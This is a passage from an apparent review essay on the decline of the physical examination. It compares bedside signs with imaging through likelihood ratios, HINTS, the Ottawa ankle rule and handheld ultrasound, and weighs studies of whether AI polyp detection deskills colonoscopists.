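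If the admitting doctor had looked at the man's skin, the surgeons might have operated a day earlier. His blood and urine results were consistent with a urinary infection, which is common in people who use catheters, and did not suggest a skin problem. He also could not feel the severe pain that most patients would have reported. Examining his skin was therefore the obvious way to find the infection, and any doctor who saw the area would have known that something was badly wrong.

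The signs may have been fainter on the first night. The published case also omits how the man fared after surgery, so it cannot show how much the delay harmed him.

Neither lack of skill nor overreliance on scans seems to explain this error well. The admitting doctor had recorded a mild pressure sore between the man's buttocks, and so had looked at skin close to the infection. Nobody had ordered a scan of the area that could have made the examination seem unnecessary. Thompson and Verghese suggest that the night resident, a woman, may have hesitated to examine a man's genitals or had trouble finding a chaperone. They also blame the handover, because a new team tends to accept the first doctor's diagnosis.

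Scans sometimes reveal what doctors missed by not examining the patient. KFF Health News' *Patients Lose When Doctors Can't Do Good Physical Exams* describes a 40-year-old woman whose doctors ordered a CT scan to look for a blood clot in her lungs. The scan showed large cancers in both breasts that had already spread. She had been in hospital several times in the previous two years, and her doctors could have felt the tumours if they had examined her chest.

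### Why the cases give no rate of harm

Such cases prove that a skipped examination can harm a patient, but not how often. To calculate a rate, researchers would need to know how many patients the doctors saw, how many of those went without a proper examination, and how many were harmed as a result. Verghese and colleagues had only stories of examinations that had gone wrong. Doctors who skipped an examination without consequences had nothing to report, so the share of the stories with a late or missed diagnosis, 76%, can't be used to estimate the risk of skipping one.

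Dividing the 208 cases by the number of patients would not give a reliable error rate either. Most of the 5,000 doctors sent no story, though some of those probably had several, and doctors never discover many of their errors. If each doctor had seen 1,000 patients a year for ten years, the 208 cases would amount to about four per million patients, but the true rate could be hundreds of times higher.

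Other researchers have nevertheless used the collection as though it measured frequency. Rosen and colleagues cite it, along with a study of diagnostic errors in outpatients, for the claim that "a large proportion of medical errors" involve oversights in the examination. All 208 cases involve such oversights because the survey collected only cases of that kind. *Analysis of diagnostic error cases among Japanese residents* reports that when researchers in the United States asked physicians about diagnostic errors of every kind, the physicians attributed 44% to problems with testing and 32% to problems with the doctor's assessment. The Japanese residents more often blamed the history and the examination, but they could choose several causes for each error, while the Americans could choose only one.

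A better study design starts with patients instead of errors. *Overcoming the barriers of teaching physical examination at the bedside* cites research in which doctors examined recently admitted patients a second time and changed the diagnosis and treatment plan in more than one in four. This figure is closer to a rate of consequential oversights, though some of the patients would have recovered under the original plan, and later tests would have caught some of the errors anyway. An article from the Royal College of Physicians of Edinburgh argues that more frequent, targeted examination would improve diagnosis and reduce testing, but acknowledges that there are no hard data yet.

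### Imaging and the other suspects

Thompson and Verghese describe doctors who could diagnose a narrowed heart valve or fluid in the chest at the bedside but will not commit to a diagnosis until the scan is back. Such doctors get less practice, lose confidence and order more scans, which is a plausible explanation of how imaging displaced the examination.

*The art of the clinical examination is still relevant in internal medicine* (Chothia, 2026) describes a recent example from Cape Town. Over the past decade, CT and heart ultrasound became available at outlying hospitals, so patients now reach Chothia's teaching hospital already scanned and often diagnosed. Trainees there used to examine patients first and then check their findings against the scan. Now they tend to see the scan result first. Chothia believes their skills have suffered, but he gives no measurements. Overcrowding in his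 admissions area also leaves trainees little time to examine patients.

Shorter hospital stays could also reduce time with patients. A hospital that discharges patients sooner admits more of them, and each admission requires new notes, orders and handovers. Chaiyachati and colleagues suggest this explanation, but their study did not test it.

Limits on working hours are the only suspected cause that researchers have tested in a randomised trial. Rules have limited American trainees to 80 hours a week since 2003, and in 2011 they also limited interns to 16-hour shifts. The 2016 observations by Chaiyachati and colleagues came from a trial that assigned some programmes to the 2011 rules and others to flexible rules with no limit on shift length. Interns spent the same share of their time with patients under both. This is fairly good evidence against shift limits as a cause, although only six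 programmes took part in the timing study and the trial did not test the 80-hour week. Shift limits may still do harm by adding handovers, as in the gangrene case.

Interns spend far more of their day on electronic records than with patients, but paperwork was a burden before records were electronic. *Are things different in the light of day?*, a 1993 study of a veterans' hospital by Parenti and Lurie, found that residents spent 25 minutes taking each new patient's history and examining them, and 29 minutes writing it up. Computers may also have changed habits by letting doctors learn about patients without visiting them. KFF Health News quotes the physician Steven McGee, who watched a resident search the electronic record for the cause of a patient's fever. The cause was an inflamed drip site, which the resident would have seen by walking down the hall to the patient.

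American insurers pay well for tests and poorly for a long, careful examination. This probably matters more for senior doctors than for trainees, who earn a salary whatever tests they order. But doctors also skip examinations where they gain less from ordering tests. Alberta Doctors' Digest quotes Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*, as saying that he attended clinics in Britain's National Health Service almost every week for months in 2019 and never saw a doctor complete anything like a full examination. This is one man's experience, but British hospital doctors are mostly salaried, so fees for tests are unlikely to explain it.

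The loss of bedside teachers is harder to separate from the spread of imaging, because teachers who rely on scans have less reason to demonstrate an examination. KFF Health News reports that the generation that taught bedside diagnosis has largely retired and that rounds have moved to conference rooms. American internists can also qualify without an examiner ever watching them at the bedside, as Thompson and Verghese point out, whereas candidates in England and Canada had to examine real patients. But the supervision figures from the 1980s suggest that many of the retired teachers seldom joined their trainees at the bedside either.

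Imaging probably gave doctors less reason to examine patients, while paperwork and poor supervision made examinations easier to skip. No study shows how much each contributed, but badge data from Johns Hopkins suggest that imaging is not the whole explanation. The interns there had the same scanners and electronic records, yet some spent 18% of their time in patients' rooms and others 9%. During morning rounds the share was 26.5% on the cancer service and 9% in intensive care. Much of the difference on rounds must come from how each service organises them, and a hospital could change that without giving up any scans.

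## Comparisons of examination findings with imaging

If doctors have become worse at hearing murmurs, patients are harmed only when hearing the murmur would have added information to the tests they get anyway. Researchers study this by comparing bedside findings with a reference standard, the test they treat as correct. The standard is a full echocardiogram for heart valves and an X-ray for a broken ankle.

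### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio is the most useful summary of such a comparison. *Handheld echocardiography in patients with cardiovascular disease* (Wierda, Bouma and van den Brink, 2022) defines it as the probability of finding a sign in patients with the disease, divided by the probability of finding it in patients without the disease. If doctors hear a murmur in 50% of people with a diseased valve and in 10% of people with healthy valves, its likelihood ratio is 5. A ratio of 1 would mean that the murmur was equally common in both groups, so hearing it would not change the probability of disease. The absence of the murmur has its own ratio, which is 50% divided by 90%, or about 0.56.

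The ratio applies to odds, not to probabilities:

post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a doctor judges from the patient's age and symptoms that the chance of valve disease is 20%. The pre-test odds are then 1 to 4, or 0.25. Hearing the murmur multiplies the odds by 5, to 1.25, which is a probability of about 56% (1.25 divided by 2.25, the odds plus one). If the doctor listens and hears no murmur, the probability falls only to about 12%.

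Few doctors do this arithmetic with a patient in front of them. Wierda and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a likelihood ratio above 5 counts as strong evidence and adds roughly 30 percentage points to the probability. The rule fails when the starting probability is very low or very high. For example, a ratio of 5 raises a 1% chance to just under 5%, and a 90% chance to 98%. MDedge's *Using likelihood ratio* therefore advises that tests are most useful when the starting probability is between about 20% and 60%.

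### The same murmur in two diseases

In *Heart murmurs in the general population*, Davidsen, Andersen and colleagues (2025) recorded the heart sounds of 2,082 adults in Tromsø, Norway, and gave each of them an echocardiogram the same day. General practitioners who had not seen the scans then classified the recordings. A distinct murmur while the heart was contracting had a likelihood ratio of 16.3 for a narrowed aortic valve, which makes it a strong sign of that condition. For a moderate or severe mitral valve leak, the ratio was only 1.3, because 8% of people with the leak had a distinct murmur, compared with 6% of people without it.

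A distinct murmur was an excellent sign of a narrowed aortic valve, but the doctor would still need an ultrasound. Only 45 of the 2,082 people had the condition, so a distinct murmur raised its probability from 2% to 26.5%. Hearing no murmur was more informative, because all 45 had at least a faint one, so a person with none was very unlikely to have a narrowed aortic valve. But that person could still have other valve disease. Nearly two-thirds of the 392 people with significant valve disease of any kind had no audible murmur.

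Two doctors rated most of the recordings and had heard more than 8,000 by the end, so an ordinary general practitioner would probably do worse. But the two doctors worked from fixed recordings and could not move the stethoscope or turn the patient. Closer attention to the murmur seems to help in detecting mitral leaks. Wierda and colleagues list a ratio of 6.8 for severe mitral leaks when the murmur spreads widely around the tip of the heart. Part of the difference must come from severity, since a severe leak is easier to hear than a moderate one.

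### Bedside tests that can make a scan unnecessary

Most people who suddenly become dizzy and stay dizzy have an inner ear disorder, but a few are having a stroke. Doctors can often tell the two apart with three eye tests, together called HINTS. In one of them, the doctor quickly turns the patient's head while the patient looks at the doctor's nose. The eyes slip off the target and jump back if the patient has an inner ear disorder, but usually stay on it during a stroke, so a normal-looking result raises concern about stroke.

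Nakatsuka and Molloy (2022) report a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 99% for the original version of the HINTS examination, higher than for an early MRI scan (*The HINTS examination and STANDING algorithm in acute vestibular syndrome*). This is a rare case in which a free examination that takes a few minutes outperforms an expensive scan.

However, the result depends heavily on the examiner. An earlier review put sensitivity at 83% and specificity at 44%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. *Diagnostic challenges of focal neurological deficits during an acute take* attributes those low figures to emergency doctors. Nakatsuka and Molloy trace them to a single study whose examiners had trained in stroke, so the figures are weak evidence of how well emergency doctors perform, trained or untrained.

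Nakatsuka and Molloy found better results when emergency doctors had lessons and supervised practice in a variant of the test. Across two Italian studies, 11 such doctors examined 450 patients, achieving a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 88%. Only 51 of the patients had a cause in the brain, and only 37 had an MRI scan, so the doctors may have missed a few small strokes that nobody discovered. In a third, much smaller study, treating doctors correctly ruled out stroke in only 37.5% of the patients who had not had one.

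Some bedside rules need far less skill. Under the Ottawa ankle rule, a doctor orders an X-ray only if the patient has pain or tenderness at certain points on the two bony bumps of the ankle, or can't take four steps. In *The Evidence-Based Physical Examination as a Patient Safety Practice*, McGee (2012) credits the Ottawa rules for ankles and knees with cutting X-rays by a third without missing any important injury.

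*Diagnostic accuracy of the Ottawa ankle rule to exclude fractures* (Gomes, Chau and colleagues, 2022) is a little less reassuring. It combined 15 studies of 8,560 adults and found a sensitivity of 91%, where earlier reviews had found 97 to 99%. In 13 of the 16 sets of results, the rule identified at least 95% of fractures, but in the other three it identified between 59% and 74%. One of those three came from a large Turkish trial, which pulled the average down. The rule is probably safe when doctors apply it as its designers intended, but a hospital would be wise to check its own results. Specificity was only 25%, so three-quarters of patients without a fracture still get an X-ray. The rule still saves X-rays because so many people come to emergency departments with sprained ankles.

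### Which information gets the credit

Another way to judge the examination is to ask doctors what led them to the diagnosis. *Utility of clinical examination in the diagnosis of emergency department patients* (Paley, Zornitzki, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) reports a study that did this for 442 consecutive patients admitted to an Israeli hospital over 53 days. A senior resident took each patient's history, examined the patient, read the available results, and recorded a diagnosis and the information that had helped most. Experienced hospital physicians repeated the process without knowing her answers. The researchers compared both diagnoses with the final one, settled at least a month after the patient went home. The resident's diagnosis was correct for 80.1% of the patients and the experienced physicians' for 84.4%.

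Rutecki (2013), in *Is the history and physical examination worth performing anymore?*, reports what the doctors credited for their correct diagnoses. The resident attributed 39.5% to history and examination together and 6.5% to imaging. The senior physicians attributed 38.6% and 6.1%. History alone accounted for about 20%, and examination alone for less than 1%.

These numbers are weaker evidence for the physical examination than they seem, though advocates of bedside medicine like them. The doctors were reporting on their own reasoning, and there was no comparison group working without the examination. A doctor who suspects pneumonia from the patient's story and then hears crackles will naturally credit both, even if the story was enough. The examination may therefore have contributed most of that 39% or very little of it.

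The share of diagnoses that imaging could decide was also limited because few patients were scanned. According to HealthExec's *AIM*, only 15.5% of the patients had a CT or ultrasound scan in the emergency department. Doctors found CT valuable for about one in three of the patients who had it. The researchers grouped chest X-rays with blood tests and heart tracings as basic tests, so X-rays did not count as imaging. A hospital that scanned every patient on arrival would report a much larger share for imaging, even if its doctors examined patients equally well.

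*Do tried-and-true methods trump imaging in the ER?* (Nafziger, 2011) reports a further objection from the cardiologist Melvin Cheitlin, who wanted a list of the diagnoses because high accuracy would be less impressive if most patients had asthma or urinary infections. The resident also spent about 40 minutes on each patient, more than doctors on most wards can spare. The study does support the narrower claim that a doctor with enough time can correctly diagnose most newly admitted patients with little help from CT.

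The one-in-four figure given earlier for repeat examinations probably comes from *Physical examination in the care of medical inpatients* (Reilly, 2003), which counted patients whose examination produced a pivotal finding. This count measures the examination's value better than dividing credit for the diagnosis does, because it is based on findings that affected the patient's care, though someone still has to judge which findings were pivotal.

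### Handheld ultrasound against the stethoscope

Doctors can now supplement or replace the stethoscope with a pocket-sized ultrasound machine at the bedside. I.M. Matters' *Focused cardiac ultrasonography's diagnostic potential limited by low specificity* (2019) describes a meta-analysis of nine studies that compared examination alone with examination plus a quick ultrasound. Adding ultrasound raised sensitivity from 43% to 84% for a weakly pumping left ventricle, the heart's main chamber, and from 46% to 71% for significant disease of the aortic or mitral valve. Specificity did not improve significantly for either.

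Likelihood ratios calculated from these figures show that ultrasound helped mainly in ruling out disease. Without it, an abnormal examination had a ratio of nearly 8 for valve disease, which is strong evidence, but a normal examination had a ratio of about 0.57, which is only weak evidence against disease. Adding ultrasound lowered the ratio for a normal result to about 0.31. For the weak ventricle, that ratio fell from 0.70 to 0.18. Abnormal findings from an examination without ultrasound are thus fairly trustworthy, and much more so than normal ones.

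*Handheld ultrasound versus physical examination in patients referred for transthoracic echocardiography* (Mehta, Jacobson and colleagues, 2014) compared the two methods in the same 250 patients. Some cardiologists examined the patients by hand and stethoscope, others used a handheld scanner, and the study checked both sets of findings against a full echocardiogram. The figures for individual valves below come from *Insonation versus Auscultation in Valvular Disorders* (Stanger, Wan and colleagues, 2019), a review of this and similar studies.

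| Abnormality | Identified by examination | Identified by handheld ultrasound |
|---|---|---|
| Any abnormality | 47% | 82% |
| Narrowed aortic valve | 88% | 94% |
| Leaking mitral valve | 60% | 100% |
| Leaking tricuspid valve | 28% | 88% |

Ultrasound also reduced unnecessary tests. Among the 108 patients with normal hearts, the cardiologists suggested further testing for 82% after a physical examination and 56% after a handheld scan.

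The narrowed aortic valve is the exception, and the difference between 88% and 94% could easily be chance. Stanger and colleagues found no significant advantage for ultrasound in any of the four studies that covered this disease. They suspect this is because the handheld devices showed the direction of blood flow in colour but lacked the form of Doppler that cardiologists use to grade a narrowed valve. Newer devices may remove this limitation. Stanger and colleagues also rated the evidence as low quality because the studies were small and none was randomised.

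Novices can do surprisingly well with these machines, but their skill can be uneven. In one study in the review, medical students with 18 hours of training found 92% of leaking valves by ultrasound, while cardiologists found 49% by examination. *Cardiac assessment accuracy by students using palm-held ultrasound compared to physical examination* (Sarig, Or and colleagues, 2022) reports on a single student with two hours of training. The student identified 52 of 64 patients with an abnormal heart, while cardiologists identified 34 by examination. But of the 35 patients whose hearts pumped weakly, the student identified only six and the cardiologists 15.

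Hospital doctors with brief training had mixed results too. AuntMinnie's *Hand-carried echo systems suitable for focused exams* describes a study in which ten hospitalists (doctors who work only with inpatients) examined 354 patients. Ultrasound helped them judge the size and strength of the heart but did not help them assess its valves. A hospital that replaces stethoscopes with ultrasound scanners therefore still has to train doctors and maintain their skills. Software may take over some of this work. *Diagnostic Tests for Stage B Heart Failure*, a 2026 review, reports that fully automated AI analysis of handheld images can match expert readings of full echocardiograms, but warns against relying on automated measurements without adequate training.

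### Which skills doctors can afford to lose

Where ultrasound is available, there is a strong case that doctors no longer need the skill of detecting leaking valves by physical examination. Other parts of the examination also seem dispensable. *Optimal Combination of Non-Invasive Tools for the Early Detection*, a study of women with acute pelvic pain, found that a standard questionnaire and an ultrasound scan were enough to detect dangerous conditions. Its results did not support the traditional examination of the abdomen and vagina. ACEP Now, an emergency medicine magazine, cites a 2005 paper which concluded that doctors should stop doing rectal examinations on virtually all trauma patients, although the standard protocol had required them for more than 20 years.

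The physician Adam Cifu accepts much of this in Sensible Medicine's *A Very Tepid Defense of the Physical Exam*. He admits to listening to hearts through T-shirts and often thinks, when reading old textbooks of physical diagnosis, that a scan would do better. His modest defense is that the examination helps doctor and patient form a relationship, tests a diagnosis the doctor already suspects, and makes the use of technology safer and cheaper. He adds that finding an expected sign makes the diagnosis more likely, while failing to find it changes little. The cardiac figures above mostly support this, although the absence of a murmur in Tromsø is an exception.

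In one of Cifu's cases, a woman had had pain in the upper right abdomen for six months. An ultrasound was normal, and a CT showed only minor abnormalities. The fifth doctor to see her proposed an MRI. The supervising physician pressed on her abdomen while she stood and found a tender spot the size of a coin. He diagnosed a trapped nerve, and an injection relieved the pain. None of the scans had been meant to detect this kind of problem, and the minor abnormalities on the CT had led the doctors to keep scanning.

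Steven McGee, who wrote a textbook on the accuracy of physical signs, argues that some diseases have no technological standard and that bedside findings define the diagnosis. His examples include shingles, drug rashes, Parkinson's disease and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. In I.M. Matters' *Bringing medicine back to the bedside*, he adds cellulitis, a skin infection, and several disorders of tendons and joints. If he is right about these, it makes no sense to ask whether a scan is more accurate than the examination, because doctors would have to judge the scan by the examination.

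Expertise also matters for such diseases. McGee cites a study of 635 patients referred with supposed cellulitis. Expert examiners decided that 33% of them had something else, such as eczema. Those patients could then avoid needless antibiotics and hospital stays.

McGee's list may shrink as technology improves. Doctors once diagnosed a narrowed heart valve by its murmur, but now define it by echocardiography. The list also supports keeping only some skills. A doctor needs to look at skin and watch a patient walk, but that doesn't mean the same doctor must be able to grade a mitral leak by ear. McGee does suggest a link between the two kinds of skill. He thinks doctors who practise the accurate signs gain confidence and become better at recognising diseases that have no test. That is plausible, but he offers no evidence for it.

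Cifu and McGee disagree more about how often the examination is decisive than about the facts. Neither defends the full traditional routine. McGee wants doctors to discard the inaccurate signs and learn the accurate ones well. For suspected pneumonia, he recommends just five findings: fever, a fast pulse, crackles, quiet breath sounds and the absence of asthma. The likelihood ratio is 8.2 for patients with four or five of these findings and 0.3 for those with none or one. If the chance of pneumonia was 20% beforehand, four or five findings raise it to 67%, and none or one lowers it to 7%.

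Studies of single signs may also underestimate how well doctors can diagnose by combining them. *Signs and symptoms of serious illness in adults with acute abdominal pain*, a 2024 review, found only 14 signs and symptoms useful for diagnosis. Yet in one study it covered, the doctor's overall impression, formed without blood tests or scans, had a likelihood ratio of about 11 for appendicitis and 25 for a blocked bowel. That impression included the history, so the examination accounts for only part of its accuracy.

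### How disuse lowers accuracy

Cifu calls the decline of the examination "a self-fulfilling prophecy". Doctors who think it is of little use practise it less and become less accurate, which makes it less useful. Suppose a practised doctor detects a sign in 80% of patients with a disease and wrongly reports it in 10% of those without, a likelihood ratio of 8. If those figures change to 60% and 25% after some years of neglect, the ratio falls to 2.4. A positive finding that once raised a 20% chance of disease to 67% would then raise it only to 38%. The doctor would order a scan either way, so the examination would start to look like a waste of time.

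HINTS illustrates how little practice doctors may get. *Usage of the HINTS exam and neuroimaging* examined the records of 380 emergency patients whose dizziness turned out not to come from the brain. Doctors ordered brain scans for 139 of them and recorded a HINTS examination for only 17 of the other 241. Many of the notes said "HINTS negative", which is ambiguous because a normal result on the head-turning test suggests a stroke. *Diagnostic challenges of focal neurological deficits during an acute take* cites a British survey in which doctors blamed poor training, lack of confidence, fear of being sued and the wish to reassure patients. HINTS dates only from 2009, and the emergency records run from 2010 to 2014, so most of these doctors had probably never learned it. The same cycle can evidently stop a new skill from spreading as well as weaken an old one.

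The cycle complicates every comparison in which the examination detects less than a scan. Cardiologists identify 28% of leaking tricuspid valves by examination, and they may miss the rest partly because they lack practice and partly because some leaks are inaudible. The Tromsø raters had far more practice than most doctors and still found no murmur in 71% of people with a significant mitral leak, which suggests that examination misses these leaks mostly because many make no audible murmur.

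Doctors also neglect some examinations for reasons other than lack of practice. The Ottawa ankle rule takes little skill to apply, yet Gomes and colleagues cite an earlier review that found no significant change in doctors' behaviour despite the rule's accuracy. The review suggested that X-rays were too easy to order, that doctors feared lawsuits, and that many in primary care had not heard of the rule.

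## Before-and-after studies of AI in colonoscopy

No researcher tested doctors' bedside skills before imaging arrived and then tested the same doctors again once they relied on it. In colonoscopy, though, many clinics already recorded how often their doctors found precancerous growths, so when the clinics installed computer-aided detection (CADe) software, researchers could compare unaided results from before and after the installation. The three main studies, from Poland, Japan and Norway, appeared in 2025 and 2026, and only the Polish one found a decline.

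### What the adenoma detection rate measures

Most cancers of the large bowel develop from adenomas, and a doctor who finds an adenoma during a colonoscopy can usually remove it straight away. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which patients had two colonoscopies in succession, which found that doctors miss about 26% of adenomas. Some missed adenomas sit behind folds and never appear on the screen. Others appear but the doctor does not notice them, and computer-aided detection (CADe) can help only with these.

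The adenoma detection rate (ADR) is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. It is a crude measure, because a doctor who finds one adenoma and misses three others in the same patient scores as well as a doctor who finds all four. Clinics use it because it predicts interval cancer, which is cancer that appears after a colonoscopy and before the next one is due. Each additional percentage point of ADR is associated with a 3% lower risk. The rate also depends on the patients. Men and older people have more adenomas, and among people with a positive stool test the ADR is typically 47 to 67%. A change in ADR is therefore evidence of a change in the doctors' performance only if the mix of patients has stayed much the same.

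Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggest that ADR predicts cancer because it reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel. Software can raise ADR by pointing out tiny adenomas already in view, without making the inspection more thorough. A gain from software may therefore prevent fewer cancers than the same gain from better technique. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that CADe reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it. By the same reasoning, a fall in unaided ADR deserves attention even if the software more than makes up for it, because the unaided rate reflects how carefully the doctor looks.

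Across 48 randomised trials with 38,986 patients, Shinozaki and colleagues found that CADe raised ADR by about 5 to 10 percentage points, depending on the system. Some trials among doctors who already found adenomas in about half their patients or more showed no significant gain. One of these, *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), reported an ADR of 58.5% with the software and 53.3% without it.

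### The Polish study

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published their study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, and Zhou (2025) describes its design and results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres installed CADe in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used the software. Budzyń and colleagues compared the colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before installation with those they did without it in the three months after.

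The 19 endoscopists (16 gastroenterologists and three surgeons) had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience. Before the software was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it was introduced, they found one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) when working without it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69).

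If the usual relationship between ADR and cancer applied here, a lasting fall of six points would raise the risk of interval cancer by nearly a fifth. However, the doctors found advanced adenomas, the large or more abnormal ones closest to becoming cancer, at about the same rate before (0.062 per colonoscopy) and after (0.063). They found cancer in six patients before and eight after. They may therefore have missed mainly small adenomas, few of which ever become cancer.

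That is only partly reassuring, because the figures for advanced adenomas are based on about 49 growths before and 41 after. The confidence interval for the difference runs from -0.03 to 0.03, so the rate could have fallen by almost half without the study detecting it.

### Other explanations for the fall

Budzyń and colleagues had no comparison group of centres without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have affected the result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points to workload. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busy doctors may withdraw the camera faster and see less, which would lower their ADR and make the software look harmful when it was not.

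This is probably the most serious rival explanation. Withdrawal times would have helped to settle it, but Zhou notes that the study did not report them. However, the two totals include only colonoscopies that qualified for the study, so the doctors' whole workload may have risen by less.

The change in the mix of men and women would have pushed the result the other way. Women made up 62% of the patients before installation and 55% after. The odds of finding an adenoma were 1.78 times as high in men, so the larger share of men should have raised the ADR by a little under one percentage point, hiding part of the fall.

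A younger group of patients would have lowered the ADR, since the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over. But the share of older patients would have had to drop by roughly 25 percentage points to explain the whole six-point fall, and the researchers adjusted for age. Sedation became slightly more common, which if anything should have made careful inspection easier. Unrecorded differences could have shifted the result in either direction.

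Zhou raises the related concern that the paper does not make clear whether all the patients examined without AI after installation were randomly assigned to that group. If staff booked patients who seemed likely to have polyps for days when the software was on, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas, and the unaided ADR would have fallen even if the doctors' skills had not changed.

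The short periods are harder to assess. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, lists seasonal variation and gradual trends among the possible explanations, and either could raise or lower the rate. The researchers told The Hospitalist that the fall was larger in centres with higher starting ADRs, which surprised them because they had expected skilled doctors to be less affected. Chance alone would produce this pattern, because a centre will usually do worse after an unusually good three months. Three months may also be too short for skills to erode fully, in which case the study would understate the long-term effect.

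A much larger American study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), gives some idea of how much ADR drifts without AI. At 97 veterans' hospitals that had not received CADe devices, ADR fell by 0.7 percentage points between the earlier and later periods. The six-point fall at the four centres is large by comparison, though an average over 97 hospitals will naturally be steadier than one over four.

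### Lost skill or changed habits

Even if the software did cause the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. The Polish doctors did 648 unaided colonoscopies in the three months after installation, only 18% fewer than in the three months before. Doctors with decades of experience probably would not lose their skill that quickly while still practicing that much. It is more likely that they had started to look at the screen differently. The researchers gave a similar explanation to The Hospitalist, describing the result as "a genuine change in behavior".

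An eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, published in *Endoscopy* in 2022, suggests how this might happen. When people watched colonoscopy videos with CADe switched on, their eyes travelled a significantly shorter distance. A doctor who expects a box to appear around each polyp may wait for the box and search the edges of the picture less. But the experiment did not test whether this habit persists in colonoscopies done without the software, which the Polish result depends on.

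*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* later printed several letters about the Polish study. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that doctors may have redirected their attention rather than simply lost ability. While software detects polyps, an endoscopist might concentrate on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve enough unaided skill for times when the software is absent or wrong, and they want hospitals to separately audit performance with and without AI. The argument is reasonable, but the Polish figures show no gain that would offset the loss, such as the additional adenomas doctors should have found if they had exposed more of the bowel.

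Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, in another of the letters, were more worried. They point out that AI does little to help detect serrated lesions, which are flat, pale growths that can also turn into cancer, and that it does not warn a doctor who withdraws the camera too fast. They also cite the eye-tracking experiment, in which viewers with CADe more often mistook normal bowel lining for polyps. Both letters recommend periods of working without AI, although the Polish doctors were already doing almost half their colonoscopies without it when their ADR fell.

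In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors agreed that the decline might be greater for serrated lesions because these take more effort to spot. The study's ADR did not include them. A third letter, from Kyle Lam, had raised the effect on less experienced doctors, and Budzyń and his co-authors answered that there was too little evidence to judge. They called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to establish whether the effect was real.

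### Three years in a Japanese hospital

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed doctors for much longer in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*. A Japanese hospital installed CADe in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the two kinds of room from January 2021 to December 2023. The researchers then matched each patient from a CADe room to a similar patient from a room without it, which left 4,712 patients, half in each group. They excluded examinations by novices.

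They tracked performance with a cumulative sum, a running total that rises or falls after each colonoscopy depending on whether the doctor found an adenoma. A lasting change in performance appears as a bend in the plotted line. They also grouped the doctors by their ADR before the software arrived. Doctors who started at 25% or more improved over the three years, even in the rooms without CADe, while the unaided performance of those who started lower did not change.

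An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists. That seems too strong for a study of one hospital, especially since the research team included developers of the software, as the editorial acknowledges. The doctors may also have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could have concealed a modest loss of skill. The editorial attributes the Polish decline especially to less experienced endoscopists, but all 19 Polish doctors were highly experienced.

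Henry and East point out that in the Japanese data, high-grade adenomas, whose cells look most like cancer, made up 3.0% in the CADe group and 4.6% in the other group. Invasive cancers made up 0.7% and 1.8%, respectively. They suggest that the software may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones.

In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers gave the underlying numbers. Doctors found 72 high-grade adenomas and 16 cancers with CADe, and 79 high-grade adenomas and 31 cancers without it. Each group had 2,356 patients, so 79 high-grade adenomas would be 3.4% of patients, not 4.6%. The percentages fit the counts only if they are shares of all the growths that doctors found, which must have been roughly 2,400 with CADe and 1,700 without. Finding more small adenomas lowers the share of serious ones, even if doctors find just as many serious ones as before.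 The number of high-grade adenomas per patient was almost the same in both groups.

The difference in cancers remains, though a split as uneven as 31 to 16 would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The researchers think the patients in the two groups differed in some way the matching did not account for. The cancers averaged about two centimetres across, and a doctor is unlikely to overlook something that size because of a box around a tiny polyp. Randomised trials also provide evidence against distraction as the explanation. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 22 trials in which doctors found advanced adenomas or cancers in 12.7% of patients with CADe and 11.5% without it.

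However, the Japanese researchers' explanation weakens their main result. If sicker patients tended to end up in the rooms without CADe, and did so more often in later years, the extra disease could have kept the unaided ADR up even if the doctors' skill declined.

### Before, during and after CADe in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics as they worked first without CADe, then with it, then without it again. They aimed for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase, and the study covered 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

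Pedersen and colleagues measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, rather than ADR. Norway's national registry records this share because it does not require a laboratory report. The researchers classed doctors who had done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies as inexperienced and those who had done more as experienced.

| Endoscopists | Before CADe | With CADe | After removal | Odds ratio, after compared with before (95% interval) |
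|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| Six experienced | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

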